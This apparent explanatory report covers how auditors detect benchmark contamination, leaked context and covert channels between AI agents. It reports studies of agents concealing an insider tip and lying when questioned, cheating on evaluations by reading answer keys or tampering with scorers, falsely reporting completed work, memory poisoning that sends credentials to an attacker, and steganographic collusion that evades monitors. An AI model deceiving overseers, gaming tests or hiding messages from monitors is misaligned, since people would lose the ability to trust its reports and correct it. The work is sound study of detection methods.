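|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 16 | 17 |

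The largest drop, 14.4 percentage points for Gemini, isn't comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues ran that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The drops for the three models that attempted every task were 6.0 to 11.2 points.

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the bug reports had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues analysed two models in detail and found that over 80% of their additional actions were attempts to navigate the project. In one Django task, the number of actions rose from 37 to 217, but the final repair was the same. Renaming seems to have taken away the models' familiarity with the projects more than any memorized repairs. Familiarity with Django is arguably a legitimate skill, and users benefit from it.

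Misleading names could also make the tasks harder even for a model that had never seen them. GPT-5.4-mini couldn't have seen the 110 tasks in the last row of the table during training, and disguising them didn't lower its score. But it solved only 19 of them, so a drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide. Nobody has run this check on the other three models.

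The other approach is to write new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested models on more than a thousand new problems modelled on a popular benchmark. Some models scored several points lower on these than on the original problems, but the best models of the time scored about the same on both.

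More recent evidence confirms that exposure doesn't always raise scores. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, in Claude Mythos Preview's training data. It then altered 100 items to change the correct answer, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. The altered items may have been slightly easier, but a model that relied mainly on memorized answers should have done much worse on them.

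### New questions and secure exams

If a model has memorized old questions, its score should drop on questions published after its *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends. But new questions can also differ in other ways that affect the score. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and only 17.3% of the 110 newer tasks. This drop is weak evidence of memorization because the newer tasks come from a different collection and human reviewers had selected the Verified tasks for being solvable.

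An auditor can estimate how much harder the new questions are by testing another model whose training ended before either set appeared. Suppose the suspected model falls from 80% on the old set to 60% on the new, while the earlier model falls from 50% to 40%. About 10 points of the suspected model's 20-point drop then remain unexplained. This estimate is rough because the same increase in difficulty doesn't lower every model's score by the same amount.

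The training cutoff may also be too recent for the comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 91.3% on ArXivMath, a set of 49 problems based on mathematics papers posted in June 2026. The training data extends to the same month, and Anthropic says it can't rule out that the model had seen some of the papers' abstracts. Problems from papers posted in July would be a cleaner test.

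Organizations that run professional exams have a similar problem when candidates share questions online. They can compare a candidate's results on *exposed* questions, which have been used before or are known to have leaked, with results on *secure* questions, which nobody outside the organization has seen. This largely removes the effect of skill, because both results come from the same person.

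Suppose an exam has 60 secure questions and 40 exposed ones, and candidates usually do 5 percentage points better on the exposed questions because they are slightly easier. A candidate who gets 30 of the 60 secure questions right should get about 22 of the 40 exposed ones. A candidate who gets 36 has beaten that expectation by 14. Allowing for chance in both parts of the exam, the standard deviation of this difference is about four questions, so an honest candidate would beat the expectation by that much only about once in 3,000 tries. That is strong enough evidence to justify an investigation, but about three in 10,000 honest candidates would still get such a result.

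The exam board can tell how much easier the exposed questions are than the others because most candidates haven't seen them. But AI models learn from much of the same public internet. If every model has seen the exposed questions, they will all do well on them, and an auditor who uses the average model as the honest reference will miss the contamination. A model trained before the leak is a useful reference because it can't have learned from the leaked questions.

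### Forecasting the past

Developers often test forecasting and trading systems on past events because waiting for real outcomes takes months. In such a *backtest*, the system receives the information available on some past date and predicts what happened next. If the model's training data continues past that date, the data may include the outcome. For example, a model with a June 2026 training cutoff might have to estimate, as of 1 January 2026, whether President Maduro will soon lose power. It could draw its answer from training data reporting that US forces captured him two days later.

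Prediction-market prices give a rough baseline for forecasting without hidden information. If the market put an event at 8% and the model says 96%, the model gains log₂(0.96/0.08) = 3.6 doublings when the event happens. If the market prices were fair, a forecaster without hidden information would have at most about a 1 in 16,000 chance of finishing 14 doublings ahead. A model that far ahead on events before its training cutoff, but level with the market afterwards, very probably remembered the earlier outcomes. Comparing the model with the market in each period also partly corrects for some periods being easier to predict than others.

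In 2025, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu reported in *The Memorization Problem* that models could recall exact values of important economic figures from before their training cutoffs, even when told to use only information available at an earlier date. Hiding company names offered little protection, because the models could often work out which company a text described.

A trading model can have an unfair advantage even if it remembers no prices. In a backtest that starts in 2020, it may favour the chipmaker Nvidia because it was trained on years of later articles about the company's success. Its written reasons might mention only facts that were public in 2020. This kind of memory is hard to detect in a single trade but can add a lot to profits over a whole backtest.

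Leaks can also come from outside the model. A web page from before the test date may contain later edits, so a search tool that filters by date can still reveal the outcome. The choice of questions can also leak answers. If a developer in 2026 collects only questions that already have an answer, "Will this minister resign before 2030?" can be in the collection only if the minister has resigned. A model could infer this without knowing about the event. A high score achieved this way would reflect a flaw in the test and would not be evidence about the model's training data.

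The safest test is to collect predictions before the outcome occurs. Backtests are useful for finding software errors and comparing strategies, but a backtested profit from before the model's training cutoff is weak evidence that the model can forecast.

### After reinforcement learning

Many contamination tests, including the one based on dataset order, depend on models assigning higher probability to familiar text than to unfamiliar text. Newer models usually go through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. This changes the probabilities a model assigns to text, but doesn't necessarily remove what it has learned about the benchmark.

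In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Wang and colleagues deliberately contaminated models by training them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Existing methods could detect the contamination at first, but after a short period of reinforcement learning, the signals that most of these methods relied on had largely disappeared. A negative result from these methods is therefore weak evidence that a modern reasoning model is uncontaminated.

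Contamination can also enter during reinforcement learning. A model may practise on a test question hundreds of times without seeing a written solution it could memorize, because only the program that scores its attempts needs the answer. Tao and colleagues studied this case in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) and found that existing detectors did little better than guessing. Their own method, which looks for questions on which the model keeps returning to the same narrow line of reasoning, did better. However, a model may also reason this way because it has mastered that type of problem.

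Tests that compare performance on original and altered questions don't depend on these probabilities, so reinforcement learning should affect them less. But they can't detect exposure that makes no difference to the score.

### How laboratories screen for memorized solutions

Developers try to remove benchmarks from training data. Anthropic described three filters in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. One removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. Another removes documents if more than 40% of their 20-token sequences also appear in a benchmark. The third looks for marker strings that benchmark authors include so that developers can exclude the files. The AIME solutions got through the filters because someone had rephrased or reformatted them.

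For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also screened the solutions after the test. Another Claude model compared each solution with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the solver had memorized it. It looked for signs such as identical comments, or identical code where other approaches would have worked, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. This method tries to compare each solution with what the solver would have written without knowing the patch and what it would have written if it knew it.

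Anthropic recalculated the scores after removing every task on which the screen flagged any attempt by any of its models. At the main setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench sets. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points.

Memorized text therefore probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. But the screen can't detect a model that remembers the idea behind a repair and writes it in its own words, and several of the flawed SWE-bench tests require only one remembered name. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate also stayed steady as Anthropic put the suspect tasks back, while the older models' rates fell. Anthropic took this as a sign that the newer model may have memorized some of the harder tasks. In one case, the model had worked out and tested its own solution before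 it seemed to recall the official one.

Some companies have dropped the worst-affected benchmarks. Anthropic left out its results for MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, because many of the images were in the training data and equivalent new questions were hard to write. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and in February 2026 recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Anthropic's April screening still found some signs of memorization in SWE-bench Pro. By September, Anthropic no longer reported SWE-bench Verified scores and had added DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks written from scratch.

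Outside testers still find memorized solutions in recent models. Endor Labs, a security company, judged that Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 38 of 200 programming tasks, almost always by recalling public fixes from its training data. "Cheated" is a harsh word for this, since the company itself notes that no instruction in the prompt can prevent such recall. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic discloses more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did in the system cards it compared, but that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's best results.

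## How can leaked context be detected while an AI system is working?

An auditor can often delete a leaked file from a folder, cut a sentence from a prompt or take a website off the list of permitted addresses, but can't remove a memorized answer from a model. Running the same system with and without the suspected information is called a *paired run*, and it gives the auditor both references directly. If the system decides differently without the information, the information probably affected its decision.

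### A third run with a different number

In the warehouse case, the forbidden file gives a weight of 1,340 tonnes. The auditor can run the agent with that file, without it, and with a copy that changes the figure to 1,420. Four agents might respond as follows.

| How the agent works | File says 1,340 | No file | File says 1,420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the file, or adds up the receipts if there is none | 1,340 | 1,210 | 1,420 |
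| Corrects the receipts using the footnote about the scale | 1,344 | 1,344 | 1,344 |
| Looks for the footnote only if a file name mentions weighing | 1,344 | 1,210 | 1,344 |
| Averages the file's figure with the receipts | 1,275 | 1,210 | 1,315 |

The third run distinguishes the third agent from the agent that copies, since the two look almost the same on the first two runs. The file's name reminds the third agent to check the scale, so its answer changes when the file is removed. But it never uses the figure, so changing the figure doesn't change its answer. Removing a file also shortens the prompt and leaves the agent with fewer documents to consider, and either could affect a decision. Replacing one number with another changes almost nothing else, and even a highly skilled agent couldn't derive 1,420 from the permitted documents.

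The fourth agent never reports the file's exact figure. Its answer rises by 40 tonnes when the figure rises by 80, so it gives the file half the weight. An auditor who looked only for exact copies would miss this influence.

The replacement has to be believable. An agent that compares the file with the receipts might dismiss a figure of 900 tonnes as a typing error, rely on its own estimate instead, and so appear not to have used the file.

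### How many runs are enough?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two identical runs can end differently. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two models factual records and asked yes-or-no questions about them. In the cases where random sampling could produce the false answer, it did so about one time in five. These included some cases where the model had rated the true answer as more likely. A single pair of runs that disagree is therefore weak evidence of leaked context.

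For a yes-or-no decision, let *p* be the probability of "yes" without the information and *q* the probability with it. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%, the auditor needs roughly

runs in each condition = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If the information raises the probability from 20% to 50%, the auditor needs about 36 runs with it and 36 without. A rise to only 30% requires about 290 of each, and a rise to 25% requires about 1,090. The last two are impractical when an agent works for hours on each task.

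Replacing the value can take far fewer runs. Suppose the auditor writes a new figure into the file before each run, drawn at random from ten equally likely ones. An agent without access has at most a one-in-ten chance of giving that figure, whatever its habits, so the chance of three matches in three runs is at most one in a thousand. This is the conditional randomization test again, with the auditor doing the randomizing. It works this quickly only if the agent copies the value. An agent whose answers only shift towards the value takes longer to detect.

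### Restarting halfway through

An agent may take hundreds of steps before it reaches the decision in question. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that rerunning the whole task is expensive and hard to interpret, since the later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Its method keeps all the earlier steps fixed, alters what the model sees at one decision, and compares samples from the two versions. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does something similar with agents that search for documents. It deletes one of ten search results and replays the task from there.

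Restarting too late can hide the file's influence. If the warehouse agent opened the file at step 10 and wrote "about 1,340" in its notes, deleting the file at step 50 leaves the figure in the notes. The auditor would see no change and might conclude that the file hadn't mattered. The auditor has to restart from a point before the agent first received the information.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, use paired runs to find out which of an agent's stored memories is leading it astray. They restore the agent to its state just before an action, with the same tools, surroundings and random seed, and have a language model rewrite one memory to remove anything suspect while keeping the harmless facts. Both versions then run to the end. Because of the randomness, Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison and take a majority vote. (If chance alone makes two runs differ 20% of the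 time, a majority of three comparisons still gives a spurious difference about 10% of the time.)

In one example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. The usual filters flag one as suspicious, but it is harmless. Another reads like a routine note but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent sends the customer's credentials there and reports a successful booking. Only rewriting the routine-looking memory prevents this, so a reviewer who judged the memories by their wording would probably have removed the wrong one.

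Testing each memory takes a separate replay, which is too slow while a customer is waiting. Pan and colleagues therefore run the replays in advance and use the results to train a second model that estimates each memory's risk before the agent acts. This is fast enough for live use, but the estimate is a prediction from past cases, so an auditor would still want to run the replay when the model flags something important.

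Replays also need a safe copy of the agent's environment. If the agent paid for a flight in the first run, it could pay for it again in the replay, so the auditor has to simulate the payment system or play back its recorded replies.

### Answers that move towards a hint

The largest body of evidence from paired runs comes from experiments on whether models admit what influenced them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the design to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. These features swayed models whose written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the idea to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. It reported the 25% acknowledgement rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

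Young repeated that experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of the six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer, which Young had picked at random. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses the same definition. Requiring a switch matters because a model that would have chosen B anyway hasn't shown any reliance on a hint pointing to B.

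The table covers the five hints that Young put into words. The first column of percentages follows from his counts of influenced answers.

| Hint | Answers that moved to the hinted option | Of those, reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 11% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 34% | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question lists this answer | 26% | 69.9% |
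| The grading program expects this answer | 47% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 54% | 79.4% |

The last hint is the closest to leaked context. It changed more than half of all answers, and in about a fifth of those cases the reasoning didn't acknowledge it. The sixth hint, which put the wrong answer first in the list, changed only about 3%. Young ran each question once per condition, so a few of those answers may have changed anyway. But chance can't explain rates of 30% or 50%, especially since Young used settings that keep random variation low.

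The acknowledgement rates are much less certain than the influence rates, because someone has to judge what counts as an acknowledgement, while counting how many answers changed only requires comparing letters. Young's two methods of judging gave overall acknowledgement rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 experiment found a rate of 39%, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found 59%, and Young found 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit than those of 2025, which may explain part of the gap.

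Many auditors would see less than Young did, because they have only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Real leaks are also usually correct, unlike these hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave like this, experiments that use incorrect hints overestimate how often a model's reasoning would mention a leaked answer key.

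Leaked context often arrives through a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with information suggesting which side the user favoured. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When the information came from a tool, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring their answer. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

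Their design includes a form of value replacement, because each question appeared with cues for both sides. Answers matched the cue in 43–58% of eligible cases, depending on how the cue was delivered. These rates don't show how much the cues mattered, since a model that always took the same side would match half of them. An auditor would want to compare, for example, how often the model took the liberal side when the cue was liberal and when it was conservative.

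Asking the model afterwards cannot replace a rerun. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. The transcripts were identical up to that question in every run, so the model had no earlier choice to report. The models also gave reasons that fitted whichever option they named.

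### An agent with an insider tip

Shkolnikov describes an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulated firm. It received a tip about an unannounced merger, traded on it and left the tip out of its report to its manager, though nobody had instructed it to lie. How often it made the trade depended heavily on whether its instructions encouraged or discouraged such behaviour.

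In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the scenario on seven open-weight models, with 100 trials for each combination of instructions and pressure. The public advice was to hold the shares. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the last made the trade and reported on it.

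| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Of those, concealed or misrepresented the tip in the report | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Of those, kept up the deception when questioned | 96.5% | 99.8% |

When the manager asked one agent directly whether it had known about the merger, the agent reasoned privately that it needed to hide the tip, then attributed the trade to market trends and technical indicators. A manager who relied on that answer would not have learned about the tip, but the trade went against the public advice and was consistent with the tip.

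How strongly the trade suggests hidden access depends on how often agents would make it without the tip. Onyame and colleagues didn't measure this, because they kept the tip in every condition. If only 5% of single agents would have bought the shares anyway, a purchase multiplies the odds of hidden access by about 7. If fear for the firm's survival would have driven 25% to gamble on them, the factor is only 1.4. Runs without the tip would measure this rate, and another run could name a different company as the merger target. An agent that switches its purchase to the new company is following the tip, however good its explanation. But in nearly two-thirds of the single-agent runs, the agent had the tip and didn't trade on it, so no test based on trades would reveal its access.

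Shkolnikov used paired runs to study concealment in two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The agent had already traded on the tip, and the manager asked whether non-public information had reached it. In half the runs, the manager already knew. When the manager didn't know, the preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen, so the chance of misleading the manager affected the answer. The effect varied with the wording of the question, from 59 points to 8 for Gemma and from 25 to 1 for Qwen. Shkolnikov argues that these results don't prove that the models had their own deceptive aim, because the prompt supplied their role and goals. An auditor who only wants to know whether the tip was used doesn't need to settle this.

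The best recent models appear to mislead less often, at least in everyday tasks. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put agents under pressure while they handled email, shopping and payments, then compared the agents' reports with the record of what they had done. GPT-6 Astra gave few misleading reports, and Claude Opus 5 gave none in the cases the judge could decide. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of misleading reports among the nine models. In one case it ran out of permitted queries and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. These tasks didn't involve a secret tip, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would have traded on one.

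### Scores that were too good

Outside such experiments, auditors usually start with a puzzling result. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes looking for unusually high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then reading those runs. One program by OpenAI's model o3 seemed to run almost infinitely fast. It had found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that instead of doing the computation.

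METR found only some of the cases by looking at high scores. When it read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating, it found many more attempts, most of which it had overlooked because they had failed. On another set of tasks, HCAST, many scores are pass or fail, so successful cheating gets the same score as legitimate success, and METR had another model search the transcripts. Checking high scores and searching transcripts both raised many false alarms, and people reviewed the flagged runs.

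METR compared the two methods on runs by an older Claude model. The score method found three cases and the transcript search found four, including two that both methods found, for a total of five. If the methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the true total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. But both methods would probably miss a well-disguised case with an ordinary score, so there could easily have been more.

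METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, where the model could see the whole scoring program. On one task, it cheated in every run. These figures include both tampering with the scoring and finding answers, but only finding answers is hidden access.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes agents that find leaked answers from agents that trick the scorer. CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test logs. It found that "solution contamination", in which an agent reaches information that improperly reveals the answer, had produced successful solutions in at least 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% from SWE-bench Verified. Tampering or other tricks to satisfy the scorer accounted for at least 4.8% on a third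 benchmark.

People checked each of those cases. According to CAISI, GPT-5 found published solutions to Cybench challenges three times and o3 did so once, while o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair. Claude Opus 4 also looked at later changes to the software, but CAISI didn't find that it had viewed the official repair. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess at least one Cybench answer, and none of the guesses worked. METR also saw agents try to read answer files that didn't exist. Such attempts can show up in a transcript but not in the agent's decisions, because the agent gained nothing from them.

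Later tests found higher rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI reads the transcripts of all its published capability tests and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated the results, but it can't be certain because its reviewers may have missed some.

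URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of a METR assessment, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Because this share counts only successes, it is larger on hard tasks, where fewer runs succeed honestly. If an agent solves 20% of tasks honestly and another 4% by cheating, one success in six is a cheat. If it solves 80% honestly, the same 4% accounts for one success in 21. Unexpected successes on very hard tasks are therefore a good place for an auditor to start.

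Nearly all of these cases were confirmed from transcripts, and few involved paired runs. CAISI's *Background* describes an exception, a test by the company Scale AI. After catching models looking up benchmark answers online, Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, and performance fell by about 15%. The drop is only a rough measure of cheating, because blocking a whole site also removes legitimate help, and copies of the answers may remain elsewhere.

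CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre now runs its coding tests entirely offline, but still lets agents install software and visit approved sites on hacking tasks. CAISI also found that its AI reviewers became more reliable once they were given the intended solution. They could then detect when an agent had reached the right answer by another route, which might be a shortcut or a better method.

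### Guessing what leaked

A paired run tests only the information that the auditor thought to remove. CAISI once found the answer to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file. An auditor who suspected that the agents were finding answers online and cut their internet access would have seen them still succeed, and could have taken that as proof of skill.

One remedy is for the auditor to first rebuild the task with only the documents the agent was meant to have and check whether the decision changes. If it does, the auditor can restore half of the removed material at a time to locate the source. With 1,024 files, ten rounds of halving are enough, though each round needs several runs because the agent's decisions can vary from run to run.

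This search works only if the fact is in one place. If the certified weight is in both the forbidden file and an old email, removing either one leaves the agent's answer unchanged, and an auditor who tests items one by one will clear both. Testing every combination of items quickly becomes impractical, since 20 items have more than a million combinations.

Some information can't be removed, such as a memorized answer or a message from another system that left no record. The agent may also notice that someone has altered its surroundings. Gema and colleagues found signs that models suspected a test in up to 14.1% of transcripts, depending on the model and where the cue appeared. An agent that ignores the forbidden file whenever it suspects a test will give the same answer in all three runs, so the auditor will find no sign that it ever uses the file.

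## Can decisions expose a covert channel between AI systems?

An auditor can remove a file and rerun an agent, but agents that work together may need each other's messages to do their jobs. Suppose the grain merchant uses two agents, an inspector and an estimator, and only the inspector is allowed to open the certified weighing. Each day the inspector sends the estimator a note about the state of the building, and the estimator decides whether the warehouse holds enough wheat for a 1,300-tonne order. If the estimator keeps deciding correctly when the ledger, the receipts and the survey all suggest the opposite, the notes may carry more than their plain meaning.

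### Why reading the messages may fail

Hiding information in an innocent-looking message is called *steganography*. Auditors traditionally look for it by comparing suspect messages with ordinary ones. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, explain why this often fails for language models. The auditor needs a sample of innocent messages, but choosing one requires knowing which messages are innocent. Two parties who share a secret key can also send messages with exactly the same statistical distribution as ordinary ones, and then no test of the text alone can do better than chance. Odd wording is weak evidence of hidden information, because training can produce it by accident. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a strange passage from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and can't tell whether it is a harmless quirk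 or an attempt at a code.

A hidden message is useful only if the receiver acts on it, so an auditor can check whether the message improves the receiver's decisions more than its plain meaning should.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues compare two agents that get the same message. One, the *receiver*, may share a code with the *sender*. The other, the *sentinel*, is a trusted agent of comparable ability that doesn't know the code. The auditor gives both agents the same task, with and without the message, and scores their decisions.

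The score measures usable information. Encrypting a text doesn't reduce the information in it, but a reader without the key can do nothing with it. Anwar and colleagues therefore define *generalised V-information*, where V is the set of strategies an agent can carry out (and not the visible information, as in the earlier equations). If X is what the agent already knows and Z is the message, then

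usable information in Z = best average score using X and Z − best average score using X alone

where "best" means the best that any strategy in V can achieve. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between the two agents:

gap = usable information for the receiver − usable information for the sentinel

The normalised gap is the gap divided by the receiver's usable information, or the share of the message's value that the sentinel can't access. For the warehouse, the results might look like this.

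| Agent | Correct without the note | Correct with the note | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator (receiver) | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Sentinel | 60% | 66% | 6 points |

The gap is 24 percentage points and the normalised gap is 24/30 = 0.8. The sentinel's 6-point gain came from the plain meaning of the notes, perhaps a remark that one bay was nearly full. If each of the four percentages comes from 100 separate cases, the gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 24 points but a plausible one for a gap of 10. The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, and a single hidden "yes" or "no" could produce all of it.

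Because current models are poor at steganography, Anwar and colleagues themselves created the difference between the agents. In one experiment, the receiver saw its own reasoning about a problem, and the sentinel saw a version with some of the words disguised. The same model played both roles, and the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were disguised to 1 when all were.

In another experiment, researchers trained models to track coin flips while reasoning in a private vocabulary. The model with the largest vocabulary gained 52 points of accuracy from its reasoning. A sentinel that knew none of the vocabulary gained about 4, for a normalised gap of 0.92. When the sentinel knew half the vocabulary, the gap was 0.29. In a third experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of disguised reasoning and tested which agents could recover a secret from what it wrote.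 GPT-4.1's advantage over every sentinel grew with training.

The result also depends on the task the auditor sets, so an auditor who asks about the wrong subject can miss the channel. One set of disguised texts produced almost no gap when the task was to solve the original problem, but a large gap when the task was to spot remarks about being tested.

A message can carry hidden information even when the gap between receiver and sentinel is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide from the summary alone. The training data tied the decision to the applicant's nationality, which the summaries weren't allowed to mention, and the model learned to convey the decision through the summaries' tone. Receiver and sentinel both decided correctly about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. Neither could infer nationality from the summaries, but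 any capable model could read the biased decision from their tone.

### The sentinel has to match the receiver

The comparison fails if the sentinel is less able than the receiver. Suppose the inspector's note contains an honest but difficult calculation from the truck receipts. The estimator follows it and improves from 60% to 90%, while a weak sentinel struggles to follow it and improves from 60% to only 65%. The gap is 25 points even though the note contains no hidden message.

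A real code can also go undetected if the sentinel is weak. A sentinel that starts at 40% and reaches 65% from the plain meaning alone gains 25 points, only 5 fewer than an estimator that gained 30. Anwar and colleagues saw this effect with a small sentinel model. At low levels of disguise, it gained more from the text than the receiver did, so the gaps were negative.

A sentinel that uses a copy of the receiver's model matches the receiver's ability, but it may also be able to decode the hidden message. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than sentinels based on the more capable GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family could partly decode the text because they reason in similar ways, although GPT-5's stricter safeguards might also explain the difference.

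They recommend using several sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists with very capable ones, a difference in skill is a less likely explanation. The auditor can also give the sentinel longer to think. In the coin-flip experiment, this reduced the gap because the sentinel increasingly worked out the private vocabulary itself. In a real audit, that would give the auditor direct proof of the code.

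The method works only if the auditor can intercept and replay the messages and the decisions are safe to repeat. The hidden content must also affect decisions during the test, so a receiver that stores that content and uses it a month later will show no gap. A receiver that recognizes the test and pretends not to understand the content will also show no gap, though it would have to guess how well the sentinel was doing to avoid standing out.

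### Rewording the message

An agent may be able to decode a message without acting on it, so *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests what the receiver does in its own work. If a code depends on the wording of a message, rewording the message should change the partner's behaviour but not an outsider's.

The experiment used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all played by DeepSeek v4-flash. In some markets, two sellers shared a bonus, and one could use a private code to tell the other to keep or lower its price. Denamganaï took messages from the records, had a model reword them without changing the meaning, and replayed the receiving seller's prompt with each version. He also gave the same messages to an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the private instructions and notes.

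The measure is the distance between the partner's choices under the two wordings, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). If the partner holds its price 90% of the time and lowers it 10% under the original wording, but holds it 40% and lowers it 60% under the new wording, the distance is 0.5. Denamganaï subtracts the distance that randomness alone would produce, then subtracts the outsider's score from the partner's. Two monitors, both using Claude Haiku 5.5, also read the messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

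| Type of market | Partner's score minus outsider's | Flagged by monitor reading one colluder's messages | Flagged by monitor reading all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and private code | 0.59 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
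| Private code and openly stated intention | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The behavioural test distinguished the markets with a private code from the rest, but neither monitor did. The monitor that read everything flagged most of the honest markets because the other sellers openly discussed price floors. It flagged fewer markets with a code than without one.

This case is favourable for the test because Denamganaï told the agents which code to use and a script wrote the sender's messages. The test can't detect a code that depends on a message's meaning, since rewording preserves the meaning, and it doesn't detect collusion through the shared bonus alone. It would also flag honest colleagues who had developed a private shorthand. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) studies monitors that examine a model's internal activity, and its controls include similar innocent groups, such as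 agents that coordinate honestly in private and agents that refuse an instruction to collude.

Careless rewording can also mislead. If it drops a useful fact, the partner may change its decision because that fact is missing, not because a covert signal was removed. A judge model rated 151 of 160 rewordings in the later markets as keeping the original meaning, but the same model had written them.

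### When actions match without any message

Sometimes the auditor has no messages to replay and sees only the agents' actions. In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) look for collusion by measuring the mutual information between two players' actions, which is how much one player's action reveals about the other's.

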